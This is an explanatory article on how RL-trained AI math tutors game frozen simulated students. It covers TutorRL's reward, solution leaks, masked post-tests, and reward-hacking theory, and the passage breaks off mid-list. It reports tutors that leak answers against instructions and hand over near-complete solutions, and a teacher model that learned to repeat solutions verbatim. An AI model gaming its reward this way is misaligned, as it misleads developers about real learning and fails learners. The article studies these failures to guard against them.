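# How AI tutors exploit flaws in simulated students

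## How a tutor is trained against a simulated student

A language-model tutor is a chat system that helps a person work through a problem, usually in mathematics, with questions, hints and corrections. General-purpose models do this poorly without further training, because their training rewards answering and a tutor often has to withhold the answer. Several research groups have recently tried to teach models to do this with reinforcement learning. They have the tutor talk to a second language model that plays the student, test this simulated student afterwards, and adjust the tutor to raise the test scores. But simulated students react to some kinds of text in ways that human learners do not, and training can lead a tutor to produce that text because it raises the scores. This failure is usually called specification gaming or reward hacking.

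In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) had an untrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, tutor a simulated student on 494 maths problems. The model reasons in private before it writes each message, and in 70% of its turns the reasoning used up the whole length allowance, so the student received an empty message. The student's score on a fresh problem of the same kind still rose, closing 10% of the gap to a perfect score. Some of that gain may be due to the 30% of turns that had content, but Macina and colleagues conclude from their wider results that much of the gain in their set-up comes from the student's own attempts. While developing their training method, they also saw "content-free turns collecting unaided gain", though they do not say how often.

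### The training loop

A language model writes by predicting the next piece of text from all the text before it, which is called its context. How it responds to a given context depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Talking to a model changes its context but not its weights. A model is frozen if its weights stay fixed for a whole experiment. In the designs described here, the student is frozen, while training changes the tutor's weights.

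In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a rule scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the system's weights so that actions that led to high rewards become more probable. Nobody shows the system the right action. Here, an action is a tutor message, and the tutor policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that picks the next message based on the dialogue so far.

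Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, built the system that Macina and colleagues later took as the starting point for their own. It goes by the name TutorRL. The tutor is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small open models. One round of training runs like this:

1. **Problem.** The program draws a maths problem with a known numerical answer. TutorRL has 10,000 of them for training, all from a collection called BigMath.
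2. **Pre-test.** The student model attempts the problem cold, many times over, and the share of correct attempts is its starting score. TutorRL keeps only problems that the student solves in 1% to 60% of 64 attempts, so there is always something left to gain.
3. **Dialogue.** Tutor and student take turns, for at most 16 messages. In about half the cases the student opens with an attempted solution, and in the rest the tutor speaks first. The tutor can end the conversation early.
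4. **Post-test.** The student model reads the dialogue and writes eight independent solutions to the problem. The share of correct ones is the post-dialogue solve rate, and its distance from the pre-test score is the simulated gain.
5. **Reward.** The program computes one number for the whole dialogue, mostly from the post-test.
6. **Policy update.** The algorithm shifts the tutor's weights, and the next round starts with a slightly different tutor and the same student as before.

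The last step needs a standard of comparison, since a solve rate of 60% is poor on an easy problem and excellent on a hard one. TutorRL uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gets its standard from repetition. For each problem the program runs eight complete dialogues from the same blank start and scores them against each other. If dialogue *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

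and the update makes the tutor's messages more probable where *A*ᵢ is positive and less probable where it is negative. Take some invented numbers. In two of the eight dialogues the tutor blurts out the answer, and the student then solves the problem every time. In the other six the tutor gives hints, and the student gets to 50%. With the solve rate alone as the reward, the mean is 0.625, the two telling dialogues get an advantage of +1.73 each, and the six hinting dialogues get −0.58. The tutor moves towards telling.

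This rule compares each dialogue with the tutor's other attempts at the same problem. The pre-test score is the same for all eight dialogues, so subtracting it from the reward would not change the advantages. Every word the tutor wrote in a dialogue receives the same advantage. If a dialogue scores well only because of one good question, the tutor's other remarks in it also become more probable.

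### Why the student is a model

A tutor can have eight conversations with the same simulated student about the same problem, each from the same starting point. This is impossible in a classroom, because a child who has heard one explanation cannot unhear it. According to the survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), the main benefit of simulation is that it makes learner interactions repeatable and lets a researcher see what would have happened if the tutor had said something else.

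Simulated students also save money and time. A TutorRL training run took about 48 hours on four graphics processors and cost roughly $400. It covered about a fifth of the training problems, with eight dialogues for each, which made some 16,000 tutoring sessions at two and a half cents a session. Real learners are too slow for this kind of training, which changes the tutor's weights every few minutes. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median learner in one large corpus of English learners' writing contributed three essays, and that collecting usable records for each person typically takes months to years.

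People simulated learners long before language models, first with hand-written rules and later with statistical models of skill. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites an earlier review of the 2010–2019 literature in which almost half of the studies offered no formal validation of their simulated learners. The newer literature is still fairly small. Of the 88 tutoring papers that Adak and colleagues coded, 15 optimize a tutor specifically for tutoring and 14 use a simulated student.

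### Kinds of simulated student

The easiest way to simulate a student is to give a strong model a persona in its prompt. Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, telling Claude 3 Sonnet to act as a student who is easily distracted. Unusually, their tutor policy only picks one of four moves (instruct, encourage, refocus, ask a question), based on a 25-number summary of the student's state, and another model writes the message. A dialogue earns +1 if the student solves the problem within the turn limit and −1 if not. The "refocus" move exists because the prompt makes the student distractible, so a persona can directly shape what counts as good tutoring. A persona also does not remove knowledge. The model can often solve the problem, and the prompt only asks it to behave as if it could not. Personas also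 imitate specific people poorly. When Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 to play as particular chess players, it chose the player's actual move 23% of the time.

TutorRL uses a weaker model as the student and lets it make its own mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solves about 25% of the TutorRL problems unaided, so its errors don't need to be scripted. Macina and colleagues use the same model without any persona and argue that its errors are real failures of the model, which a tutor has to diagnose before it can fix them. That is a good argument against role-play, but it does not make the errors childlike. They concede this, because language models lack the working memory, emotions and developmental misconceptions of human learners. The prompts in both projects also steer the student's manner somewhat, by telling it that a scored test is coming and that it should collaborate with the teacher,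 who has more experience in maths.

A third option is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on real learners' recorded answers. Yang and colleagues did this for 60 people across chess, English writing and mathematics, and their chess models matched the player's real move 51% of the time.

The last kind of simulated student is a predictor that outputs only the probability that the student will answer the next question correctly. It derives from knowledge tracing, a family of methods that estimate a learner's mastery of a skill from the sequence of right and wrong answers so far. Adak and colleagues describe a 2025 tutor by Alexander Scarlatos and others that uses this approach. It learns to prefer replies that score well on a mix of teaching quality and predicted correctness. The prediction replaces a post-test and gives the tutor feedback at every turn, which makes training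 easier. But the tutor's score is only as good as the prediction, because no student actually answers the question.

### TutorRL's reward and what it produced

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues knew that a reward on solve rate alone would favour telling, so they added a penalty. The core of their reward is

*r* = *r*_sol + (*r*_ped − 1) · λ

where *r*_sol is the share of the eight post-test solutions that are correct, *r*_ped is 1 if the judges accept the dialogue and 0 if they do not, and λ is the weight of the penalty. (Small bonuses and deductions for formatting come on top.) The judge is another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It reads each finished dialogue with two sets of instructions, one about leaking the solution and one about tone and length, and gives two verdicts on each. A single rejection among the four costs the tutor λ.

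If the judge rejects the two dialogues in the invented group of eight where the tutor told the answer, λ = 0.5 lowers their reward from 1.0 to 0.5. That equals the reward for the hinting dialogues, so the update favors neither approach. At λ = 0.75 their reward falls to 0.25 and the advantages change sign, to −1.73 for telling and +0.58 for hinting. To discourage telling, the penalty has to exceed what the student gains from hearing the answer, which differs from problem to problem.

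On 500 problems held out from training, with a different judge model (Gemma3-27B) checking for leaks, the tutors came out as follows.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues that leak the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
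| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The row for λ = 0 is one of the few direct demonstrations of the problem in a trained tutor. Training more than tripled the student's improvement, but it also tripled the leaks. The tutor was instructed not to reveal the answer at any point, and the reward overrode that instruction. The student starts at about 25%, so a rise of 36 points brings it to about 61%, close to the 66% of these problems that the tutor model solves on its own. This is roughly what one would expect if the student were copying whatever the tutor worked out, though Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues do not test this reading.

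With the penalty switched on, leaks drop sharply and much of the gain remains. The gain does not fall steadily as λ rises (it is larger at λ = 1.25 than at 0.75 or 1.0), so λ gives only rough control. Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a model built for tutoring, had the best score on a separate measure of teaching quality and leaked in under 1% of dialogues, yet it raised the student's solve rate by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM holds back too much. It is equally possible that the test undervalues tutors that hold back, because the student is tested on the tutored problem with the conversation still in view.

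Low leakage does not guarantee good teaching either. The paper's example of good guidance is a dialogue from the λ = 0.75 tutor. In the problem, someone means to press the square key but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number entered was therefore 81, and the right answer is 81², or 6561. The tutor states that the answer is 81, asks the student for the answer, and congratulates the student on working it out alone when the student replies "81". Neither set of judge instructions includes a check that the mathematics is right. The post-test would catch this error because it compares the student's answer with the known one, but a reader looking for guided discovery could easily miss it.

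A year later Macina and colleagues put a TutorRL model through their own environment and found that in 83% of dialogues it either supplied the solution outright or left only a trivial step. They call this handover. Most of the difference from the table above probably comes from their broader rule, which also counts naming the key method before the student has tried anything. By that rule, the same base model before training hands over in 93% of dialogues, where the earlier judge had found 29%. The broader rule is less likely to explain their other finding. Training had given TutorRL an advantage on the tutored problem, but the advantage did not appear when the student tried a new problem of the same type with the tutor's messages hidden. The simulated gain there was 0.13 for TutorRL and 0.14 for the untrained model.

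All of these figures describe Llama-3.1-8B. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that every student response and reward in their framework is synthetic, and that the method "has not been validated with real students". They add that measuring real learning would require a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned to other problems, and warn that an underspecified reward can lead the tutor to find shortcuts.

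### What a frozen student can learn

Nothing in the loop ever changes the student's weights. When a dialogue is over the program discards it, and the next one begins with exactly the same student. The pre-test and the post-test therefore measure one unchanged model under two conditions:

pre-test score = P(correct answer | problem)

post-test score = P(correct answer | problem, dialogue)

Apart from small differences in the wording of the test instructions, the two scores differ only because of text in the context. Macina and colleagues formally define the student's state of knowledge as whatever the dialogue so far enables it to do. A clear explanation can raise the second score, but so can the bare answer, if the test repeats the tutored problem, or a solution attempt that the student wrote by itself while the tutor sent blank messages. Unlike a human learner, who remembers something after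 the conversation ends, the frozen student has only the transcript, and only for as long as the program leaves it in the context.

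## When a higher score counts as teaching and when as exploitation

Some tutor messages that raise the simulated gain would help a person just as much, while others work only on the student model. Telling them apart requires comparing the simulated gain with the gain a person would get from the same messages, which the training program never computes.

Let *S* be a tutor policy's average simulated gain over many problems and dialogues. Let *H* be the average gain that the tutor's intended human learners would make if the same tutor taught them and they took the same test under the same conditions. Both use the same test, even if it is a poor one, so that any gap between *S* and *H* comes from the students rather than the test.

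A trained tutor exploits its simulated student, relative to some reference tutor, if three things hold:

1. *S* is higher for the trained tutor than for the reference.
2. *H* is not higher.
3. The mismatch comes from an artifact, meaning a regular way in which the simulated student responds to tutoring and human learners do not. Training must also have made the behaviour that triggers the artifact more common because it raised *S*.

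The usual reference is the same model before training. Condition 3 excludes luck on a small test set and habits that a tutor picks up in training for no particular reason. It also excludes the blank messages that Macina and colleagues saw from an untrained model, since no training had favoured them. The content-free turns they noticed while developing their own method come closer to exploitation. But people also improve by practising alone, and nobody measured how much people would have gained from the same empty turns.

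### Errors of level and errors of ranking

No simulated student will get human gains exactly right. Write *b* for its error on a given tutor, so that *S* = *H* + *b*. For two tutors A and B,

*S*(A) − *S*(B) = [*H*(A) − *H*(B)] + [*b*(A) − *b*(B)]

If the simulator overstates both tutors' scores by the same amount, the scores are too high but the difference between them is correct. This is an error of level. An error of ranking occurs when the simulator overstates the worse tutor's score by more than the better tutor's, and the excess is larger than the real difference between them, so the worse tutor gets the higher score.

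The numbers in this example are invented. Tutor A asks the student to find the faulty step, while tutor B states the correction and asks the student to agree.

| Tutor | Human gain (points) | Simulated gain, level error | Simulated gain, ranking error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 35 |

Suppose the untrained model behaves like A in half of its dialogues and like B in the other half, and that GRPO compares eight dialogues, four of each kind. If the human gains were the rewards, the mean would be 10 and the standard deviation 5, so A's dialogues would get an advantage of +1 and B's −1. With the level error, the mean is 30 but the standard deviation is still 5, so the advantages are the same and training pushes the model toward A, as it would with real learners. With the ranking error, the advantages swap signs and the model learns to behave like B in every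 dialogue. Its simulated gain rises from 30 to 35 while the human gain falls from 10 to 5.

The simulator in the last column overstates A by 10 points and B by 30. It ranks B higher because the 20-point difference between these errors exceeds A's real lead of 10 points. If the simulator had overstated B by only 15 points, A would still have won, 25 to 20.

Level errors still cause some problems. A published simulated gain will be too high. If the simulated student solves everything after any dialogue, all eight rewards are equal and the tutor can't learn from them. A simulator that exaggerates the differences between dialogues preserves their ranking by solve rate, but can change their ranking by a reward that includes other terms. For example, a penalty of 0.75 for leaking the answer deters leaking if hearing the answer has a true effect of 0.4 on the solve rate, but not if the simulator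 doubles that effect to 0.8.

Training therefore needs a simulated student that changes realistically in response to different tutor actions, which Adak and colleagues call interventional fidelity. They distinguish this from producing realistic errors and dialogue, and from matching the learner's ability level. A model could make very childlike mistakes and still reward the wrong tutor. They also warn that a simulator good enough to rank questions by difficulty may be useless for evaluating a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

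### Hackable pairs

The idea of a ranking error has a general form in the theory of reinforcement learning. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider two reward functions, one that the designer truly cares about and a proxy that stands in for it. Write *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under each. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

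*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

If *S* is one and *H* is the other, this means the set contains two tutors that the simulator ranks in the wrong order.

A proxy can leave things out and still be safe. In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. But a proxy that rewards only the attic scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0, although the owner prefers the two rooms, 2 to 1.

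The main result of Skalse and colleagues is that such safe omissions are impossible once the set includes every policy that may act at random. The two rewards must then order all policies identically, unless one of them is constant. Both rewards in their setting score the same behaviour in the same environment, whereas in tutoring a person replies differently from a Llama model, so the conversation takes another course. Their definition still applies, since it needs only two numbers for each tutor. Their general proof does not, because it uses the fact that both rewards depend on the same visits to the same states. But their shorter argument, for policies with memory, does apply to *S* and *H*, because it requires only that a policy can choose at random between two others.

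Three hypothetical tutors have simulated gains (*S*) of 10, 20 and 30 points and human gains (*H*) of 0, 12 and 20, so the simulator ranks them correctly. A fourth tutor chooses randomly before each dialogue whether to behave like the best of the three, with 55% probability, or the worst, with 45%. Its average simulated gain is 21 and its average human gain is 11, so it beats the middle tutor on *S* but loses to it on *H*. Ruling out every such reversal requires *H* to be an exact straight-line function of *S*, which no simulated student will achieve.

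So practically every simulated student is hackable, and we learn little about a particular one by knowing that it is. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A simulated student can be hackable even if training never finds the reversed pairs.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also think the condition too restrictive and define reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed block the on-ramps to keep the highway flowing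 freely, and the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

For tutoring, the untrained model is an obvious base policy, and the definition of exploitation takes its reference tutor from this idea. Its threshold, however, differs from that of Laidlaw and colleagues. They would count the invented tutor B, whose human gain fell from 10 to 5, but not a tutor whose simulated gain doubled while its human gain stayed at 10. Their threshold is sensible for someone who mainly wants to avoid making things worse. But developers take a rise in simulated gain as evidence that the tutor teaches better, and that conclusion is wrong if *H* is flat.

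### Hard cases

The verdicts here follow from the definition. No experiment has tested them on people.

**Telling the answer to the tested problem.** A person who hears the answer and then faces the same problem also scores higher, so *H* rises with *S* and condition 2 fails. This is specification gaming, but the tutor exploits the test rather than the student. Changing the test question would help, but replacing the simulated student with a real child would not. The TutorRL model trained without a leak penalty mostly fits this case. The tutor does exploit the student if the answer sits somewhere in a long conversation from which a language model retrieves it exactly and a person would not, because the student's unusual memory then accounts for some of the higher score.

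**A reminder to check one's work.** The reminder "Go over each step before you answer" may well improve a language model's solutions, and it may also improve a careless pupil's. If it helps both equally, the tutor is not exploiting a flaw, although nobody has learned any mathematics and the designer may want a test on which reminders don't help. If pupils have often heard the advice and ignore it, while the model always complies, the model's compliance is an artifact, and a tutor that has learned to give the reminder to raise the score is exploiting it. The message is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing how pupils and the model respond.

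**Some hints help only students who already know the method.** A student model that has the technique in its weights can act on "try completing the square" at once. The hint also helps a pupil who learned the technique last year and forgot to use it, but not one who has never met it. It is therefore good teaching for a revision class and possible exploitation for beginners, so *H* must be defined for a specific population. A developer who trains one tutor for both groups has two values of *H*, which may differ.

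A simulator can give a true explanation too much credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tutor learns to explain clearly in the first half of training, which raises *H* by 5 points and *S* by 20. The tutor is teaching, so the definition of exploitation does not apply, however inflated the score. In the second half, the tutor learns to announce after each explanation that the student has mastered the topic, which adds 10 points to *S* and nothing to *H*. Over the whole of training, *S* rises by 30 and *H* by 5, which looks like weak but real progress, even though the second half taken alone is pure exploitation. It makes sense to apply the definition between successive versions of a tutor as well as from start to finish, since an early real gain can hide a later false one.

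The same explanation can do harm even without such additions. If another tutor would raise *H* by 10 but *S* by only 15, training will select the over-credited explanation, and people will gain 5 points instead of 10. This is still an improvement over the untrained model, but it counts as exploitation when compared with the other tutor.

A researcher might find that a student model agrees with any correction, including irrelevant ones. This flaw counts as exploited only once training has made a tutor more inclined to use it. Much of the evidence about simulated students shows only that such flaws exist, so it supports a claim about risk rather than about what trained tutors do.

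### Private codes between teacher and learner

Computer scientists who study teaching mathematically ran into a related problem decades ago. In their models, a teacher picks examples, a learner guesses a concept from them, and good teaching means needing few examples. The easiest way to need few is for the teacher and learner to collude. In *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, Goldman and Mathias (1993) wanted a teacher that could adapt to a particular learner and a protocol that prevented collusion.

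A made-up case shows what they had to prevent. The possible concepts are three sets of whole numbers from 1 to 8, in an agreed order: the odd numbers, the primes, and the numbers below 6. To teach the second set, the teacher shows 2 and says that it belongs. To teach the third, the teacher shows 3 and says the same. The learner ignores membership and reads the number as the set's position in the list. It always finds the right set from one true statement, but it infers nothing from the fact that the number belongs to the set.

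Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, give the condition that most of the field took over from a 1996 paper by Goldman and Mathias. Let *T*(*C*) be the examples that the teacher uses for concept *C*, and *L*(*E*) the learner's guess from a set of examples *E*. Then teacher and learner are collusion-free if

*L*(*E*) = *L*(*T*(*C*)) whenever *E* contains *T*(*C*) and everything in *E* is true of *C*

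This means that further true examples must not change the learner's answer. The code above fails this condition. Suppose the learner receives both statements, that 2 belongs and that 3 belongs. Both are true of the primes and of the numbers below 6. The learner would have to answer both "primes" and "below 6", because the pair includes the lesson for each. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that a collusion-free learner exists for a given teacher exactly when there is no such clash, meaning that no two concepts are each consistent with the other's lesson.

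Specialists disagree about whether Goldman and Mathias's condition captures collusion. Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, think it can be too weak. Take the four sets {0,1}, {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,0}. A teacher can identify every set by naming its first member, or every set by naming its second, and both schemes satisfy the condition. But a learner told that 1 belongs to the set must know which scheme is in use to choose between {1,2} and {0,1}, and that looks like a private agreement. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, instead require that teaching not depend on how the examples and concepts are ordered or labelled. Some teacher-learner pairs meet this criterion but fail Goldman and Mathias's.

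The worry about codes also applies when the tutor and student are both language models, perhaps more strongly. Zilles and colleagues note that a human teacher and a machine might be unable to agree on an ordering, because the human doesn't represent concepts as the machine does. Two models trained on much of the same text probably share many associations that no pupil has. Reinforcement learning also requires no agreement, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. A tutor could in principle end up with phrasing that works on the student model for reasons no person could follow. This is an inference from the theory, and the published results on TutorRL, whose tutor and student come from different model families, do not show such a code.

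The analogy fails in some important ways. In the theory, the designer chooses teacher and learner together, but a frozen student cannot learn a code, so the tutor can only use responses that the student model already has. "Collusion" is the wrong word for this because only the tutor adapts. The theory's teacher can also present only true examples, while a language-model tutor can write anything, including wrong mathematics.

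The condition on the learner doesn't transfer well either. In the theory, the learner succeeds only by identifying the whole concept, so passing the test means knowing the material, but a post-test covers only a few problems. A tutor that says "the answer is 6561" can easily satisfy the condition, since the student can keep repeating 6561 however many true remarks follow. People also often get confused when a teacher adds more true facts, so a simulated student that fails the condition may just be realistic. The criterion of Zilles and colleagues is more useful here. If a tutor's messages work because of what they mean, rewording them without changing the meaning should mostly preserve their effect.

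### The objection that nobody observes *H*

Training never measures *H*, and researchers seldom measure it afterwards. Of the 88 tutoring papers that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 measure learning gains in people and only one tests transfer to new material or delayed retention. A critic could say that a definition that includes *H* is useless in practice because nobody will ever be able to apply it.

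*Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) defines reward hacking by things a program can observe. A tutor is reward hacking if it earns a large share of the best available reward and also breaks certain rules of good teaching by more than a set amount. One rule requires a minimum average mental effort over any ten interactions. The experiments used simple hand-coded learners, not language models, and gave the tutor eight possible actions. One action, encouragement, was designed to add nothing to the learner's mastery. An agent rewarded only for engagement chose it 25.8% of the time, and an agent whose reward gave mastery the largest weight chose it more often, at 32.6%.

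Those agents hacked a reward that measured the wrong thing, without exploiting any flaw in the simulated learners. The study also shows a problem with leaving learning out of the definition. An agent rewarded only for mastery broke the effort rule in 39.1% of windows, because it explained a lot and set few exercises. The agent trained under the rule broke it in only 5.8%, yet the two agents' learners gained almost exactly the same amount. A rule like this detects unapproved teaching methods, which may or may not be ineffective.

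*H* makes the claim of exploitation testable in three ways, only the last of which needs people. If a tutor's improvement comes from an artifact, it should shrink when a different student model without that artifact takes the test. The improvement should survive when someone removes the instruction and keeps only the feature that triggers the artifact. It should disappear in a trial that compares the trained tutor with the reference on real learners.

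The cheaper checks mostly bear on condition 3. They can show that the gain depends on a quirk of one model, but not that human learners lack the same quirk. A developer also can't simply use a stronger model in place of people. Laidlaw and colleagues did something similar in their chatbot experiment, using a large reward model as the true objective and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train on the large one for comparison because they had found that enough optimization could hack it too. The critic is right that no one can establish exploitation from training records alone. A developer can build a strong case that a gain is an artifact of the simulator, but needs a trial with human learners to show that they gained nothing.

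## Putting the test material into the student's context

A frozen student reads its context when it takes the test, so a tutor can raise the score by leaving useful text there. Language models readily continue patterns they have already read. When a sentence starts like an earlier one, a model tends to finish it the same way, and when a solved problem comes before an unsolved one of the same form, the model tends to reuse the steps. This happens whether or not the earlier text explains anything.

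The text can do more or less of the student's work. Suppose the test asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, one of the test problems that Macina and colleagues print. Beforehand, the tutor might do any of these things:

- state that the answer is 53
- write 85,085 = 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 and leave the adding to the student
- advise the student to keep dividing by the smallest prime that fits
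- work through a different number, 34,034, from start to finish

In the first case the student only has to find a number and repeat it, while in the last it has to carry out the same procedure on new figures, which is what good teachers use worked examples to teach. There are no sharp boundaries between the cases in the middle.

A human pupil who has just heard "53" will also write 53, but the student model can copy far more because every word of the conversation is still in its context. The gap between simulated and human gains should therefore grow with the length and detail of the tutor's messages, though nobody has measured this.

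### A teacher that repeated the solution

The clearest demonstration of plain copying comes from a project unrelated to human learners. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a small model to write explanations for fine-tuning other models. The teacher model receives a problem and its correct solution and writes a text that leads from one to the other, without any dialogue. To score the text, the program gives it to a frozen student model and measures the probability that the student assigns to the solution.

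The first part of the reward measures this directly:

*r*_SS = avg log π_s(*s* | *t*, *q*) + α · min log π_s(*s* | *t*, *q*)

Here *q* is the question, *t* the explanation, *s* the solution and π_s the probability that the student assigns. The average and the minimum run over the solution's tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The logarithm is 0 when the student is certain of the next token and negative otherwise, so 0 is the best possible score. With α = 0.01, the minimum gives slightly more weight to the token with the lowest probability.

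An explanation that contains the solution word for word gets close to 0, because the student only has to say it again. Cetin and colleagues foresaw this and added a second part:

*r*_KL = avg KL(π_θ(*t* | *s*, *q*) ‖ π_s(*t* | *q*)) + α · max KL(π_θ(*t* | *s*, *q*) ‖ π_s(*t* | *q*))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At every token of the explanation, the program computes the divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's. The teacher (π_θ) has access to the solution, while the student has access only to the question and the explanation up to that point. The full reward is *r*_SS − λ · *r*_KL, with λ = 3.

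Suppose the teacher opens with the answer and is certain of its first token, while the student would have given that token a probability of 1%. The divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the teacher instead writes a step the student would have given 50%, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7. So the second term favours explanations in which every step looks like a reasonable continuation to someone who doesn't yet know the answer.

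Cetin and colleagues trained another teacher without the term to see what it contributes. That teacher learned only to repeat the solution in its explanations, and they attribute this to "the repetition tendency of pretrained student LMs". They then fine-tuned fresh copies of a 7B model on about 17,000 explanations from each teacher and tested them on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

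| Explanations used for fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the model as it was) | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Teacher without the KL term | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Teacher without the min and max | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Teacher with the full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |

Students of the repeating teacher did worse than if they had studied nothing. This is strong evidence because it comes from a trained teacher and uses a measure of lasting learning (a change in the student's weights) that was never part of the reward.

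The row without the minimum and maximum shows a milder shortcut. When the divergence is a plain average, a teacher can offset one hard step by adding easy ones around it. The teacher in that experiment wrote explanations almost twice as long as those in the best rival dataset, with many steps that only reworded earlier ones.

A KL penalty would be awkward for a human tutor because it discourages anything the student finds improbable, including methods the student has never seen. This matters less for Cetin and colleagues, whose student model already has most of the relevant mathematics in its weights.

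### Leaving out only the last step

Tutoring projects have mostly tried to stop copying by forbidding the tutor to reveal the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested TutorRL's student on the tutored problem with the dialogue in view, and relied on a judge and a penalty to enforce this rule. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps that kind of test but filters the tutor's messages. The tutor is Qwen3-8B and the student is Qwen3-1.7B, which solves 36% of the evaluation problems unaided. A checker model looks for the correct final answer in each tutor message. If it finds the answer, the message never enters the student's context and the tutor receives a scripted complaint instead.

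The filter blocks only the final answer. Xu and colleagues let intermediate calculations and partial solutions through, arguing that broader judgments of leakage can also punish legitimate help. In the prime factors example, the filter would stop "53" but pass "5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, now add them up", so the student would only need to add five numbers to get the test question right.

A second filter makes different simulated students accept different kinds of messages. For example, one accepts only messages that break the problem into subgoals, and another only messages that compare two approaches. The tutor has to find out which student it has. Students solved an average of 48.6% of the problems after tutoring by the untrained model, 52.7% after tutoring by a model trained with the TutorRL method, and 69.0% after tutoring by the model trained on varied students.

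Some of that improvement probably comes from the tutor writing messages that suit the student's preferences, since a blocked message can't help. But that doesn't explain all of it, because with a student that had no such preferences, the tutor trained on varied students still reached 76.2%, against 63.1% for a tutor trained only on that student. However, the test repeats the tutored problem while the student can still see the messages it accepted, so these scores can't show whether the student understood the method or just finished a nearly complete solution.

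Xu and colleagues also had 96 high-school teachers compare single replies from the trained and untrained models. Excluding ties, the teachers preferred the trained model's replies 79.6% of the time. This counts against the idea that the tutor just gives away solutions, though the teachers judged how well a reply would teach, and nobody tested students. The tutor's design raises the question of whether it exploits partial solutions, but no result shows that it does.

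### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues argue that the test is at fault. If the student will copy whatever helps, the test should use a problem the tutor has not solved, and the tutor's words should be removed from the student's context before the test. They built both changes into their training environment and used it to train four tutors, called EDUARDO, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The student is the same frozen Llama-3.1-8B that TutorRL used.

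Macina and colleagues first needed a second problem for every tutored one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large Google model, rewrote problems from the BigMath collection with new numbers or a new story while keeping the structure of the solution. It then solved the variant in a fresh context, and the researchers kept the pair only if the two answers agreed. The student model attempted each version 16 times. The researchers rejected a variant if the student solved it more than 75% of the time, or if its solve rate differed from the original's by more than 37.5 percentage points. After dropping pairs at the extremes of difficulty, they had 8,671 left, with 8,238 for training and 433 for testing. In the training pairs, the student solved 28.9% of the originals and 28.0% of the variants.

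When the dialogue ends, the program replaces each tutor message with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages unchanged. The student then gets the near-transfer problem and writes 16 solutions. This is the masked post-test, and it resembles an exam where pupils may bring only their own notes.

The program converts the result to a normalized gain:

Δ = (*p*_post − *p*_pre) / (1 − *p*_pre) if *p*_post > *p*_pre, and otherwise Δ = *p*_post − *p*_pre

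where *p*_pre and *p*_post are the shares of correct solutions to the new problem before and after tutoring. A student that goes from 20% to 40% has closed a quarter of the distance to a perfect score, so Δ is 0.25. Going from 60% to 80% closes half the distance and gives 0.5. A loss counts in plain points.

Whether the gain counts depends on two conditions, which Macina and colleagues call gates. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the finished dialogue and votes three times on each gate.

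1. **Correctness.** The dialogue fails if the tutor says something false, confirms a wrong step or lets a student's error stand until the end. It also fails if the tutor has the student repeat material that the tutor supplied.
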